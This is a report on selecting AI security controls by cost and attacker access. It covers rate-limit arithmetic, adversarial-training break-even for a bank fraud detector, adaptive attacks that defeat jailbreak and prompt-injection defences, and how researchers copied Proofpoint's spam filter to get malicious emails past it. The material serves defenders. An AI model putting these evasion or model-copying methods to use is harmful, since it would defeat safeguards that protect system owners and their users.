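# Choosing AI security controls by their cost and the attacker's access

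## What an attacker can reach, and what each control costs

AI security is the work of protecting AI models, and the products that contain them, from people who want to fool, misuse, copy or steal them. A control is any measure that makes an attack less likely to succeed, or less harmful if it does. For example, the organisation that runs a model can cap the number of requests a user may send, hide part of the model's output, check requests for harmful content, require users to identify themselves, restrict access to the file that holds the model, or train the model to withstand attack.

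Controls cost money and annoy customers, and each one stops only some attackers. A cap on requests hinders an attacker who has to send thousands of them, but not one who works privately on a copy of the model and sends a single request at the end. An organisation therefore has to ask what the attacker can already reach before it asks whether a control is worth the money and the annoyance to customers.

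### Levels of access

An attacker with the least access sees only a model's final decision. For example, a person who uploads a picture to a social network learns only whether the filter let it through. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls attacks that rely on these decisions alone "decision-based."

Many models return a score or probability with the decision, such as 0.93 for "spam". This is much more useful to an attacker than the decision alone. If a small change to the message lowers the score to 0.88, the attacker can tell the change helped, even though the message still went to the spam folder. NIST calls attacks that use these scores "score-based".

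A chatbot returns whole paragraphs, and some also show the written reasoning that leads up to the answer. Someone who collects enough of these replies can use them as worked examples to train another model.

An attacker has black-box access if they can only send inputs and see the resulting decisions, scores or text, and know nothing else about the model. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they use the same interfaces as ordinary customers. The attacker may not need an account with the model's owner. According to MITRE's *AI-Enabled Product or Service*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, a product that contains a model can reveal details of that model in its logs or metadata.

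A similar public model gives attackers another kind of access, because they can prepare an attack on it without touching the target. The stand-in is called a surrogate model, and using the prepared attack on the target is called a transfer attack. OWASP's *Input threats* lists what can serve as a surrogate: another supplier's model for the same task, a model the attacker trained, a replica made from the target's own outputs, or the same model, bought, downloaded or stolen. (OWASP is a software security non-profit, and the chapter is part of its free guide, the AI Exchange.) Transfer works because models that learn the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between one answer and another. Sometimes the surrogate and the target are nearly the same, since many products run on the same rented model and so share its weaknesses, according to MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access*. The target's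 owner usually can't withdraw this access, because someone else released the surrogate.

The last thing an attacker can reach is the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. An attacker who has the weights and the model's design has white-box access and can study the model offline without limit. According to MITRE's *Full AI Model Access*, the attacker can then build and test an attack where it is hard to detect. No request reaches the owner's servers until the attack is ready.

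NIST defines the white-box category more broadly, to include the training data, and places a range of "gray-box" cases between the extremes, such as an attacker who knows the design but lacks the weights. Partial knowledge can help an attacker much less than full knowledge. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, cite tests under realistic conditions in which gray-box attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks.

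### Four kinds of attack

Evasion means altering an input so that a model misjudges it, as when a spammer rewords a message until the filter passes it. An attacker can do this by seeing only the model's final decisions, but it takes less effort with access to the model's scores, a surrogate model or the model's weights.

Jailbreaking means getting a chatbot to produce output its owner has forbidden. One example, from slides by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, is output harmful to others. The attacker must be able to send text and read the reply, and can first work out the attack by trial and error on another chatbot.

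Model copying means training a second model on the outputs of the first until it behaves much the same. MITRE's *Extract AI Model* describes an attacker who repeatedly queries a private model and uses the answers as labels to train their own, perhaps just to avoid paying per query. Labels may be enough to copy a simple classifier, but an attacker copying a chatbot wants the full text, and the reasoning if it is visible. Engineers call model copying distillation when the copy is meant to gain the original's abilities.

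Weight theft means taking the file that contains the model's weights. It requires access to the computers that store or run the model, or an insider who already has that access, so limiting public queries doesn't prevent it. A successful thief has white-box access from then on, which makes each of the other attacks easier.

### What the controls cost

| Control | What it takes from the attacker | Main costs |
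|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Speed, and cheap trial and error | Heavy users wait or leave |
| Hiding scores or reasoning | Feedback on near misses; material for a copy | Customers lose information they may need |
| Screening classifier | Requests or answers that it judges harmful | Computing, delay, false positives |
| Monitoring of use | The chance to probe unseen for weeks | Staff time, false alarms |
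| Vetting of users | Anonymity and cheap extra accounts | Lost customers, staff time |
| Guarding the weights | The offline copy | Staff time, slower work for engineers |
| Adversarial training | Weak spots in the model itself | Computing, accuracy |
| Regular retraining | Attacks that worked on the last version | Computing, staff time |

Besides costing money, these controls can make a service worse for legitimate users. Adversarial training, in which engineers train the model on inputs built to fool it, takes extra computing and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. A screening classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers, has to run every time, which adds delay and raises the price for customers. It can also block legitimate requests. If a service handles a million legitimate requests a day and its classifier wrongly blocks one in a thousand, it turns away a thousand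 of them every day, whether or not anyone attacks. OWASP advises running a detector on normal traffic first and setting its threshold where the false positive rate is still tolerable.

Hiding a model's confidence scores withholds them from users who need them, such as a doctor who must know how sure the model is about a scan. OWASP suggests rounding the scores or adding noise in such cases. It also warns that an attacker can recover some of the hidden information by slightly changing an input and watching when the decision flips, so hiding scores works mostly by making the attacker send more queries.

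Vetting can be as simple as asking for a credit card. Raff and colleagues recommend such barriers because they set a minimum effort for every attack, however clever. They also suggest checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand and retraining every quarter so that attacks become outdated. They concede that these steps add friction for users and work for staff, but argue that measures around the model are easier to reason about than attempts to make the model impossible to fool.

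Some organisations can use only part of the table, depending on whether they rent, download or train their model. If an organisation rents a hosted model, the supplier secures the weights and the serving computers, and the organisation remains responsible for its own application, user identities and monitoring. An organisation that downloads and runs a model also has to secure the machines. One that trains its own model is responsible for all of these, as well as the training data and the finished model file.

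### How a rate limit works

A rate limit caps how many requests an account may send in a given time. It usually works as a token bucket. Each account has a bucket of tokens that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum, each request uses some tokens, and the server refuses requests when the bucket is empty. An owner can also cap the total across all accounts. OWASP recommends the per-account limit as the first choice, with a total limit against attackers who spread their requests over many accounts.

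The delay that a per-account limit imposes is simple to calculate:

T = Q / (n × r)

Here Q is the number of queries the attack must send to the target, n is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and r is the rate the owner permits each account. OWASP gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 queries against a limit of one per minute. With one account, the attack takes 10,000 minutes, or about a week. OWASP says this may be enough to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, especially if somebody is watching for the attack.

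With 1,000 accounts the same attack takes ten minutes.

An attacker who can take longer needs far fewer accounts. Rearranging the formula gives n = Q / (r × T), so seven accounts can finish the 10,000 queries within a day. Phone verification adds little to the price of an account. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports the average price of passing the text-message check for a fake account in the year to July 2025: $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan. At the American price, a thousand verifications would cost about $260, and seven would cost less than two dollars. These averages cover more than 500 online platforms, though, and an AI company may also ask for a payment card or an identity document. The verification services are also unreliable. In Cambridge's tests with fake American Facebook accounts,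 one large vendor's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Still, attackers do obtain accounts in large numbers, and the campaigns to copy Anthropic's chatbot Claude used thousands.

In theory, a total limit closes this gap. If all users together can send at most R requests a minute, the attacker cannot exceed R either. With R at 100, the thousand accounts need 100 minutes instead of ten. But legitimate customers share that limit. A service whose customers send 5,000 requests a minute at noon would turn most of them away if it set R at 100, while a limit above 5,000 would let the attacker finish in a couple of minutes when other traffic is light. Total limits therefore suit small services with predictable use.

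Commercial limits are also far above one request a minute. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company sets limits per customer organisation, starts new customers low as part of its defence against fraud and abuse, and raises the limits as they build up a history. One table on that page allows 4,000 requests a minute for Claude Fable 5.2, so 10,000 queries would take two and a half minutes. The same row also caps output at 100,000 tokens a minute, a token being a piece of text about the length of a short word. If each answer runs to 1,000 tokens, only 100 answers fit into a minute and the 10,000 take an hour and 40 minutes. For an attacker who wants long texts, the token cap therefore determines r.

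Low rate limits can work where the work is slow. OWASP mentions medical imaging, where nobody has reason to submit thousands of scans an hour. In emergency dispatch and fraud detection under tight time constraints, however, a limit could block the function the system is there to perform.

### How many queries an attack needs

The other unknown in the formula is Q, and OWASP gives typical values for it by type of attack. The last column applies the formula to those values, assuming one account that sends one query a minute.

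| Attack | OWASP's typical count | Time at one query a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion without knowledge of the model | Thousands | About 17 hours per thousand |
| Evasion with a visible patch or sticker | Tens | Under two hours |
| Transfer attack | Zero on the target while preparing | None |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | One to many | From a minute up |
| Extracting training data, or slipping instructions to a chatbot | Dozens to hundreds, often from ready-made inputs | Under an hour to most of a day |
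| Model copying | Grows with the variety of inputs the model handles | No general figure |

OWASP adds that an attacker with full knowledge of the model typically needs about a tenth as many queries for evasion as one with none. These figures are rules of thumb, and the first row seems to overstate how many queries an attacker needs, since NIST reports that recent black-box evasion typically takes fewer than 1,000. A defender who plans for 10,000 queries when the attacker needs 1,000 overestimates the delay tenfold.

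*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports the median number of queries that several decision-based attacks needed to fool a standard image classifier with a small change to the picture. The medians ranged from 328 to 9,731, depending on the attack and on how the size of the change was measured. At one query a minute, those attacks would take between five and a half hours and nearly a week. The first attack of this type took more than 100,000 queries, and later ones cut that by a factor of between ten and a thousand, so an owner who sets a limit against today's best attack should expect to revisit it.

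Counting all queries alike misses something, because a content filter punishes some of them. In those experiments at least half of each attack's queries landed on the wrong side of the filter, where a real platform would flag them and might suspend the account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore price an attack as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged the much larger cost of one that the filter catches. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter they estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

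They then tried two attacks on a commercial detector of sexual images. The ordinary version needed 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. A stealthier version needed 311 queries, but the detector flagged only 79. The detector imposed no penalties, but the researchers calculated that on a platform that restricts an account after seven violations, the ordinary attacker would need 25 accounts and the stealthy one 12. Both attacks use far fewer queries than the 2,400 posts a day that Twitter, now X, allows a single account, so a cap like that would not have slowed them. A rule about violations forces the attacker to keep buying accounts, though at the Cambridge prices 25 American verifications cost only $6.50.

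The larger effect may be on detection. Attacks described as stealthy can still be noticeable, and *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on evasion, argues that even a few hundred bad queries are plenty to alert a defender. Reducing that number further can require many more harmless-looking queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) considers a stealthy attack that makes about a million of these for every 100 flagged ones. If X suspends an account after ten violations, the flagged queries use up ten accounts. The million others, at 2,400 a day, use up about 400 if the attacker opens a new account each time one reaches its daily limit. The volume cap is therefore useless against the attack with 311 queries but hinders an attacker who tries hard to avoid being flagged, so the two rules are more effective together than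 either is alone. Attackers can adapt by taking both kinds of query into account, and a method that Salmani and colleagues designed to do this improved on earlier attacks by up to 40% in some settings.

### When the attacker has a similar model

All of this arithmetic assumes that the attacker has to experiment on the target. OWASP recommends limits on access and volume, general detection of odd inputs and reduced output, "unless the attacker can use a similar or same model to perform the attack". With a good surrogate model, Q falls to almost nothing, perhaps the one request that delivers the finished attack, and T falls with it whatever the values of n and r.

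For transfer attacks, OWASP therefore removes rate limits, detection of suspicious series of inputs, and hidden scores from its list of evasion controls. It adds protection against theft and copying of the model instead, unless the model is already public. Most of the remaining controls don't depend on observing the attacker's search for a working input. A detector that examines each input separately can still catch a transferred attack, because the attacker has to submit it at least once, and vetting still limits who can submit it.

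How well attacks transfer is less settled. OWASP says that attacks are more likely to succeed the more closely the surrogate resembles the target, but also that attacks from simpler surrogates tend to transfer effectively. The 33% ceiling that Raff and colleagues cite for gray-box attacks implies that many fail, but a one-in-three success rate may be enough for an attacker who can freely make three different attempts.

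A rate limit still has some value before the attack, while the attacker is looking for a surrogate model. An attacker who finds no suitable public model may have to make one, for example by querying the target and training on its answers. The rate limit slows those queries, and the logs record them. However, NIST notes that several research groups have built surrogates without explicitly querying the target.

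## When adversarial training pays for itself in a fraud detector

A rate limit does little against an attacker who develops attacks on a surrogate model, but adversarial training can still help because it makes the target model harder to fool. A bank considering it for a fraud detector has to weigh the attacks it would stop against the extra computing and a loss of accuracy that affects every transaction.

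### How the training works

In ordinary training, a computer shows the model an example, measures how wrong the answer is (a number called the loss), and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Adversarial training adds a step: before adjusting the weights, the computer alters the example to make the loss as large as it can. The method got its standard form from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the goal as

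min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y the correct answer, θ the weights, L the loss and E the average over the data. δ is the attacker's change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For images, S usually limits the change in each pixel value to a small amount, such as 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

The attack is the inner maximization, and training is the outer minimization. The computer adds a small random change to each image in a batch. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the pixels raises the loss fastest, moves each image slightly in that direction, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. After several such steps, it adjusts the weights to lower the model's loss on the altered images. It computes a new attack for the next batch because the weights have changed.

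The owner has the weights, so it can train the model against a white-box attack, which is stronger than most outsiders can manage. But the protection covers only the changes in S, the set of changes allowed in training. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their classifier of handwritten digits with larger changes than it had trained on, its accuracy fell sharply just past the training limit. A bank would have to define its own S based on what a fraudster can change, which includes the amount, the shop and the time of day. A fraudster can't easily change how long a stolen account has existed.

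### What the extra computing comes to

Raff and colleagues, citing Mądry and colleagues, say that a robust model takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one. The attack steps account for much less than that. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that each step takes about as much computation as a weight update, so K attack steps multiply the computation by roughly K + 1. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and 40 on the handwritten digits, which gives factors of about 8 and 41. Shafahi and colleagues report that training on CIFAR-10 took 5,418 minutes with the seven-step method and 780 minutes with ordinary training, a ratio of about seven.

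The larger figure may come from the size of the network. Mądry and colleagues made the layers of their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider because resisting attacks takes a bigger model. That multiplies the arithmetic by roughly a hundred, so comparing the wide hardened network with a narrow ordinary one would give a factor of several hundred. But the wide network is also more accurate on ordinary images, so an owner might choose it even without adversarial training.

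Later methods reduced training time further. Shafahi and colleagues used a single gradient calculation for both the attack and the weight update, which brought the time down to 785 minutes. Their model classified 46.8% of attacked images correctly, against 45.8% for the seven-step model, and was slightly worse on ordinary images. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to a single-step attack and started it from a random change. One pass over the data then takes as much computation as two ordinary passes, and with other speed-ups they trained a model to 45% accuracy under attack in six minutes.

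The cheap, one-step version of adversarial training can fail badly. Wong and colleagues trained a model this way without the random start, and it was 85% accurate on ordinary images but 0% accurate under a stronger attack. They call this catastrophic overfitting, meaning the model learns to resist only the one-step attack used in training. *SORA*, a 2026 paper on fast adversarial training, still uses the one-step method as a baseline to test whether newer methods avoid the problem. An owner who uses one-step training to save money has to test the model with a stronger attack than the one used in training.

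At the other extreme, the most robust models reach the range that Raff and colleagues give. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained their best CIFAR-10 model on 500 million images, most of them synthetic. They estimate that ten attack steps make each training step use nine times as much compute. An ordinary run of 200 passes over the 50,000 original training images uses 10 million images. With 50 times as many images and nine times the compute for each, training the same network takes about 450 times as much compute.

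Even so, the run took only a modest amount of compute because the images are tiny. It used a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, or about four weeks on one high-end processor at the chip speed Bartoldson and colleagues assume. Knowing how many times as much compute adversarial training takes therefore helps the owner little until they know how much ordinary training takes.

### Accuracy with and without an attack

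Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. In 2026 the model by Bartoldson and colleagues was still first on CIFAR-10, with 93.68% ordinary accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The runner-up scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowered its robust accuracy to 73.10%.

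| CIFAR-10 model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, ordinary training | 95.2% | Not given |
| Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The two robust figures come from different attacks, but the progress is real. It may not go much further. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90% however much computing power an owner uses, partly because some altered images no longer match their labels. From a small test with three team members, they estimated that people would also get about 90% right.

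The loss of ordinary accuracy is harder to estimate. Mądry and colleagues measured a loss of eight percentage points on the same network. Comparing today's best robust model with today's best ordinary model would mix the effect of the training with differences in design. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of this loss in 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, points out this problem in leaderboard comparisons. The loss also grows with the difficulty of the task. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, Shafahi and colleagues measured 78.8% accuracy with ordinary training and 59.9% with the seven-step method.

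### The break-even

Raff and colleagues compare the average cost of a prediction with and without adversarial training. The last column gives values for a fictional fraud detector, with costs in units of c_n.

| Symbol | Meaning | Fraud detector |
|---|---|---|
| A | Accuracy of the ordinary model on ordinary transactions | 0.95 |
| z | Accuracy lost through adversarial training | 0.05 |
| p | Share of transactions that someone has shaped to fool the detector | 0.01 |
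| c_n | Average cost of an ordinary error | 1 |
| c_a | Cost of an attack that succeeds | 100 |
| D | Extra cost of the training, divided by the number of predictions the model will make | Varies |

The ordinary model gets a share 1 − A of ordinary transactions wrong and, by assumption, every attack. Its errors cost, per transaction,

c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a·p

The hardened model gets a share 1 − A + z wrong, whether or not the transaction is an attack. With the extra training, it costs

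c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a·p(1 − A + z) + D

Training pays if the second sum is smaller than the first, and subtracting one from the other gives

p·c_a·(A − z) > (1 − p)·c_n·z + D

The left side is the losses from attacks that the training prevents, and the right side is the extra ordinary errors plus the cost of the training. Raff and colleagues make the same comparison, but their printed equations contain two mistakes. The second equation lacks a factor z beside c_n, and the third has a minus sign where the cost of successful attacks should be added. Their results are still correct for the simple case, where both kinds of error cost the same. In that case, ignoring D, training pays only if z is less than p × A. If 1% of transactions are attacks and the ordinary model is 95% accurate, the hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate.

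Few hardened models lose so little accuracy, which is one reason Raff and colleagues advise most companies against adversarial training. But they say it is unrealistic to assume that all errors cost the same. If a bank approves a loan to an honest customer by mistake, the customer may still pay it back, or a court can order repayment. A fraudster may have moved the money abroad and laundered it, so the error can cost orders of magnitude more.

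That is why c_a is 100 times c_n for the fraud detector. The left side is then 0.01 × 100 × 0.90 = 0.90, and the right side is 0.99 × 0.05 + D, or about 0.05 + D. Adversarial training is worthwhile unless D is more than about 0.85.

To see whether D could be that large, suppose an ordinary error costs the bank $5, the detector scores ten million transactions a quarter, and the bank retrains it every quarter. Suppose also that ordinary training costs $100,000, the top of the range that Raff and colleagues quote. If adversarial training takes eight times the computing, it adds $700,000, or seven cents per transaction, so D is 0.014. At a hundred times the computing, it adds 99 cents per transaction, and D is 0.2. Adversarial training stops paying for itself only at a thousand times, where D is 2. If ordinary training costs $1,000, even a factor of a thousand adds only ten cents per transaction.

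The lost accuracy is the bigger expense in the eightfold case. It causes about half a million more wrong decisions a quarter, which cost almost $2.5 million at $5 each.

If the bank introduces a cheap identity check that cuts p from 0.01 to 0.0001, the left side falls to 0.009 while the right side stays at 0.05 + D, so adversarial training would lose money even if the computing were free. With these costs, the training breaks even at about one attack in 1,800 transactions, so the check must stop about 94% of attacks to bring p below that point. If it stops only half, the left side is 0.45 and the training is still worth adding.

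Identity checks can fail too. Raff and colleagues describe fraudsters who used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office and took $77 million. The researchers suggest fingerprints, or registration in person with a cryptographic key. These would be harder to fake but would cost the bank and its customers more.

### Attacks that still succeed

The formula is generous to the hardened model. It assumes that an attack fools the model no more often than an ordinary transaction does, which is 10% of the time in the example. If e is the chance that an attack still succeeds on the hardened model, the condition becomes

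p·c_a·(1 − e) > (1 − p)·c_n·z + D

The value of e depends on the attacker's access. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 model both directly and through surrogate models, and the table applies their results to the fraud detector with p set to 0.01. Results on images are a rough guide to results on transactions, so the figures only illustrate how much e matters.

| Attack on the hardened model | e | Losses prevented, in units of c_n |
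|---|---|---|
| Raff and colleagues' assumption | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Transfer from an ordinary model | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Transfer from a separately trained hardened copy | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| White-box, Mądry and colleagues' model | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| White-box, Bartoldson and colleagues' model | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The assumption is roughly correct for an attacker who prepares on an ordinary model, but far off for one who has the weights. The prevented losses are still well above 0.05 in every row, so for any e in this range, the bank's decision would depend much more on p.

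The formula also assumes that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model. If only a share s succeeds, the factor (1 − e) becomes (s − e). With s at 0.33, Raff and colleagues' ceiling for gray-box attacks, and e at 0.14, training prevents the losses from only 19% of attacks. Training still saves more than it costs if D is small, but the break-even rate rises to about one attack in 380 transactions.

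### Where Raff and colleagues recommend it

Raff and colleagues sort nine combinations of attack and access by how much an average company should worry about them. Poisoning means tampering with a model's training data. Inversion means extracting that data or copying the model through its answers.

| | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
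| Inversion and model stealing | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the owner is negligent, and "impractical" ones need so much information that they aren't worth the attacker's effort. "Solvable" attacks can be handled with another control. For the extraction of training data, the paper suggests differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that answers reveal little about any one record. Only the two "realistic" combinations justify a robust model. According to the paper, copying a model is also rarely worth the effort, a view that the later campaigns to copy Claude tested.

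The ratings depend on rough values for p, z, D and c_a, such as "low" or "large", which Raff and colleagues chose by judgement. They set p near zero for every white-box attack because someone with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. For example, a person who can secretly alter a hospital scan to fool a diagnostic model could probably just alter the patient's record.

They do recommend robust models to governments and their suppliers, companies whose models go into other companies' products, and anyone whose systems offer attackers a high reward, including banks. A bank's fraud detector is therefore an exception to their general advice. In their case studies, robust training helped most after a breach had exposed the model or its data, or when the owner had shipped the model to users who could take it apart, as with the antivirus program Cylance. Even for a bank, they would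 start by listing the models in use and the plausible attacks on each, harden only the models at highest risk, and change the surrounding process wherever that is cheaper.

They expect the balance to shift. As companies close ordinary security holes, fooling the model may become the easiest attack left, so they want companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

### How often attackers try

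A bank can't look up its own p, but it can estimate an upper limit using the random checks that Raff and colleagues recommend. If a random sample of n transactions contains no attacks, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that p is below the break-even of one in 1,800, the bank would have to check about 5,400 transactions and find no attacks. The checkers also have to recognise attacks, but a successful attack on a fraud detector looks like a normal purchase, so some will be found only when the real cardholder complains.

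There is little public evidence on how often attackers use the methods from the research literature. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company's detector of phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades but still worked. They have also published screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

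That supports Raff and colleagues' view that white-box attacks are rare, but doesn't prove it. A fraudster who gets past a detector has no reason to report it, and the victim may never learn how it happened. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." Newer work hasn't added much. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats that no concrete evidence of such attacks exists and calls most defences against them expensive for the benefit they provide. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the first point, so it isn't independent confirmation.

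Attackers can do well without gradients. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted their solution last and the third-placed team submitted first, which suggests that query counts alone are a poor measure of an attacker's effort. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could replace the gradient with random changes and keep the best of them.

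All attempts to fool the bank's detector count towards p, including crude ones, so p may be much higher than the lack of gradient attacks suggests. But crude tricks may fall outside S, the set of changes the model trained on. In that case e may also be high, which would reduce the benefit of training. For example, if fraudsters split a large payment into many small ones and the training only varied the details of single payments, the training may not help at all.

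A layered system can catch some of these tricks before they reach the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defence, in which the first layers block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep learning at the bottom. The result also arrives after a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell which layer caught the message. When estimating p, a bank with such a system should count only the attacks that reach the model.

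### Attackers who adapt

Both e and p can change once attackers know about the training. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much e can change for language models. It tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, using attacks adapted to each one. The success rate rose above 90% for most of them.

Three of the defences train a model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. Nasr and colleagues used automated methods that propose an attack, score the result and improve the next attempt.

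| Defence | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| StruQ | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | 96%, against 2% in the original test |

The original test of MetaSecAlign used a fixed list of attacks. A model can learn to resist those and remain vulnerable to others, much like the image models that Wong and colleagues trained on one-step attacks. Nasr and colleagues make the same comparison and say that training gives meaningful protection only if it includes a search for new attacks throughout, as in Mądry and colleagues' method, and then only against the kinds of attack covered by the search.

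Their results are a worst case in one respect, because they gave the attacker a large computing budget and didn't try to measure how hard each defence was to break. A defence that failed against 96% of attacks might still deter a fraudster with little time or money. But automated search wasn't their strongest attack. In a subset of the tests, it succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a contest collectively succeeded every time.

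To measure e, a bank therefore has to pay skilled people to attack the hardened detector and let them adapt as they learn how it behaves. Relying on a fixed list of old attacks instead can lead the bank to the wrong decision. If that list gave an e of 0.02, the bank would expect the training to prevent losses of 0.98 per transaction, in units of c_n. If adaptive attackers then succeeded 96% of the time, the training would prevent only 0.04, less than the 0.05 that the lost accuracy costs.

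## Proofpoint's spam filter and OpenAI's API, whose outputs helped outsiders copy them

Hiding part of a model's output costs almost nothing to run, unlike adversarial training, but some customers lose information they use. Proofpoint and OpenAI both sent out more numbers than most customers needed, and outsiders used them to copy Proofpoint's spam filter and part of OpenAI's language models.

### How two researchers copied the filter

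Proofpoint sells email security to companies. In 2019 its Email Protection product wrote several scores for each incoming message into its header, the technical part of an email that mail programs normally hide. Nick Landers and Will Pearce worked for Silent Break Security, a firm that tests its clients' defences by attacking them. In *42* (Landers and Pearce, 2019), a talk at the DerbyCon security conference, they discussed how machine learning could help with this work, and they also published code. The AI Incident Database's *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019) reprints their description of the code, which attacks Proofpoint's scoring "by stealing scored datasets" and building "a copy-cat model for abuse".

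PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which republishes MITRE's entry on the case, describes the steps. The researchers collected emails with their scores and chose one score, mlxlogscore, because it correlated with the spam and phishing scores. It usually ranged from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer emails. They then trained a surrogate model, a neural network that predicted this score from the words in an email, ignoring their order. They searched the surrogate offline for the most influential words and found, for example, that "asset" and "calculation" were associated with good scores and "software" and "unsub" with bad ones. They used these findings to write malicious emails that got better scores from the real filter.

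According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, the filter scores each word and labels an email as spam if the overall score is too low. That would explain why a few well-chosen words could get a spam email past the filter.

MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* (30 March 2020), the official entry in the public list of software flaws, rates the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The rating assumes a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so it covers the leaked scores but not any spam they help to deliver. Raff and colleagues cite the entry in their references as CVE-2019-20364, with two digits swapped, and seem to have copied the mistake from the title of Proofpoint's own response. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20364* (2020), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, shows that the swapped number belongs to an unrelated flaw in the chat server Openfire.

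### What Proofpoint changed

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20364* (2020) accepts that the flaw affects every version of Email Protection but plays down the danger. It says the copied engine, MLX, detects only spam, not viruses. The vast majority of customers also use a newer engine, which updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so a copy trained on a batch of old scores doesn't describe the newer engine. The company changes its spam rules every five minutes, and the product doesn't use mlxlogscore, an intermediate value, directly to block spam.

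The last argument is the weakest. Landers and Pearce picked that score because it correlated with the others, and the emails they wrote did better on the live system. The argument about the newer engine is stronger, because an email that fools MLX still has to get past an engine the attacker has no copy of. But neither PromptRiskDB nor Proofpoint reports the share of altered emails that got through, so the only support for the second engine's value is the company's own claim.

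Raff and colleagues accept this and conclude that the case calls for no particular remedy, because the attack did not affect the rest of the detection system. That is a fair reason not to pay for adversarial training, but the remedies Proofpoint offered its customers were far cheaper.

The first remedy deals with bounce messages that revealed the filter's scores. An outsider could send an email to an address that didn't exist at a customer's company. Proofpoint's filter scored the email and passed it on to the company's mail server, which found no such recipient and returned a bounce message containing the scores. This let outsiders get scores for any text they chose. Proofpoint recommended a setting that checks the recipient first, so that these emails never reach the mail server.

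That setting doesn't protect against a person who already has a mailbox at a customer's company or has broken into one. The second remedy, which Proofpoint listed as optional, also protects against them by letting the customer stop the filter from writing the scores into the header. Customers mostly used the header to see scoring results in other services, and the company said that removing it had no effect on the filtering. Without the scores, an administrator has less information about why the filter caught an invoice, and any other software that sorts mail by score needs a new rule.

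Proofpoint still relies on several layers of protection and some secrecy. Its description of its current threat detection models mentions "multilayer protection" and regular retraining on feedback from live use (Proofpoint, 2026). The company withholds the training methods to protect them.

### Why a rate limit would not have helped

Proofpoint's scores arrived with ordinary mail. If a company has 1,000 employees who each get 50 outside emails a day, anyone who can read all their mailboxes can collect 50,000 scored examples a day without sending any queries. A cap low enough to prevent that would block legitimate mail.

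A limit could have slowed the version of the attack that used bounces, because a mail server can refuse a sender who keeps writing to people who don't exist. But it would have slowed only the collection of the filter's outputs. The attackers searched for useful words on their copy, where Proofpoint couldn't see the attempts.

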